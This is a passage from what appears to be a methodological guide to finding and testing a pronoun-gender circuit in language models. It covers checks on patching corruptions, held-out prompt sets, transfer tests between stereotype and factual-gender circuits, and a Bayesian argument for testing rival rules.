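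The broad corruption, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for confirming a circuit, tests whether the circuit contains what the model needs when all the cues change together. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of models' explanations of their own behaviour, warns that changing one concept at a time misses interactions. It also warns against irrelevant or incoherent edits, so every corrupted prompt should still read like an ordinary sentence.

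Before searching for a circuit, researchers should check that each corruption works as intended. *CircuitKIT* includes checks for token counts, consistent labels and how much the model's behaviour changes. If a corruption hardly affects the answer, patching has little to measure, but discarding every such pair could bias the sample towards prompts on which the model relies on one cue. Researchers should report how many pairs they discard.

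The ablation must not supply the answer either. In the pronoun task, keeping binding heads active only at the technician's pronoun would prevent those heads from processing the customer's pronoun, which is the same mistake as S2 Hacking. The heads should stay active at both pronouns.

### Steps 5 and 6: held-out prompts and the final claim

The held-out prompts should come from a generator that uses different wording and was preferably written by someone else. The dataset of Gautam and colleagues could work. According to Trinley and colleagues, a single sentence about another person lowers models' accuracy on it by 34%, while humans make almost no errors. But the target person always comes first in this dataset, so the prompts with the opposite order would still be needed. Even a separate generator can share an assumption with the original one.

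The prompts in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* would be less suitable for testing a pronoun circuit. They already contain "he" or "she", and the model must choose a continuation that fits one of two people. The circuit could fail on these prompts just because the model has to predict that continuation instead of a pronoun.

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) show why it is useful to include different gender cues in a held-out set. They found circuits for gendered predictions from names, gendered nouns such as "sister", stereotyped nouns such as "nurse" and other cues, then tested each circuit on the other prompts. Circuits found on names recovered the least performance on those prompts, and circuits found on gendered nouns recovered the most. They suggest that the circuits found on gendered nouns transferred better because those nouns were more varied.

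Veloso and Schütze's circuits for stereotypes also worked well on factual gender, and their circuits for factual gender worked well on stereotypes. They conclude that the model entangles the two, although transfer tests alone can't show that it uses the same mechanism for both. A prompt where the stereotype and the factual gender conflict, such as one that calls a technician "she", would test this more directly.

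Finally, the researcher should repeat the search on new or bootstrapped samples, using each corruption and more than one ablation value, and report the spread of effects as well as the average. Grouping the prompts by their edge scores could suggest where an average mixes two mechanisms.

The final claim might be that certain components account for a stated share of one model's preference between "he" and "she", on prompts that introduce two people by occupation, under a named ablation. It should come with separate results for each corruption and for the held-out prompts. Calling these components "the gender circuit" would claim much more than these experiments could support.

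### Why rival rules help more than a larger sample

Every set of prompts carries assumptions. Ordinary text may pair "technician" with "he" more often than with "she", so stereotype and binding often favor the same pronoun. A balanced dataset removes this correlation but no longer reflects how often a model encounters each situation. Which distribution is appropriate depends on the purpose.

A larger sample from one template makes an average more precise, but it can't separate rules that make the same predictions on every prompt. For two rules $H_1$ and $H_2$ and results $y_1, \dots, y_n$ on prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, Bayes' rule gives

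$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, H_1)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, H_2)},$$

if the results are independent under each rule. When both rules predict the same probabilities, every factor in the product is 1, and a million prompts leave the odds where they started. Suppose instead that binding gives "she" a probability of 0.9 on some prompt and the stereotype rule gives it 0.2. If the model answers "she", that one result multiplies the odds in favour of binding by 4.5.

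The same reasoning applies to patching results if each rule makes clear predictions about them. It can't protect against a rule that nobody has listed, as the first-pronoun rule shows. A model might also use special components to resolve conflicts between the rules, so researchers should check the circuit on ordinary prompts too.
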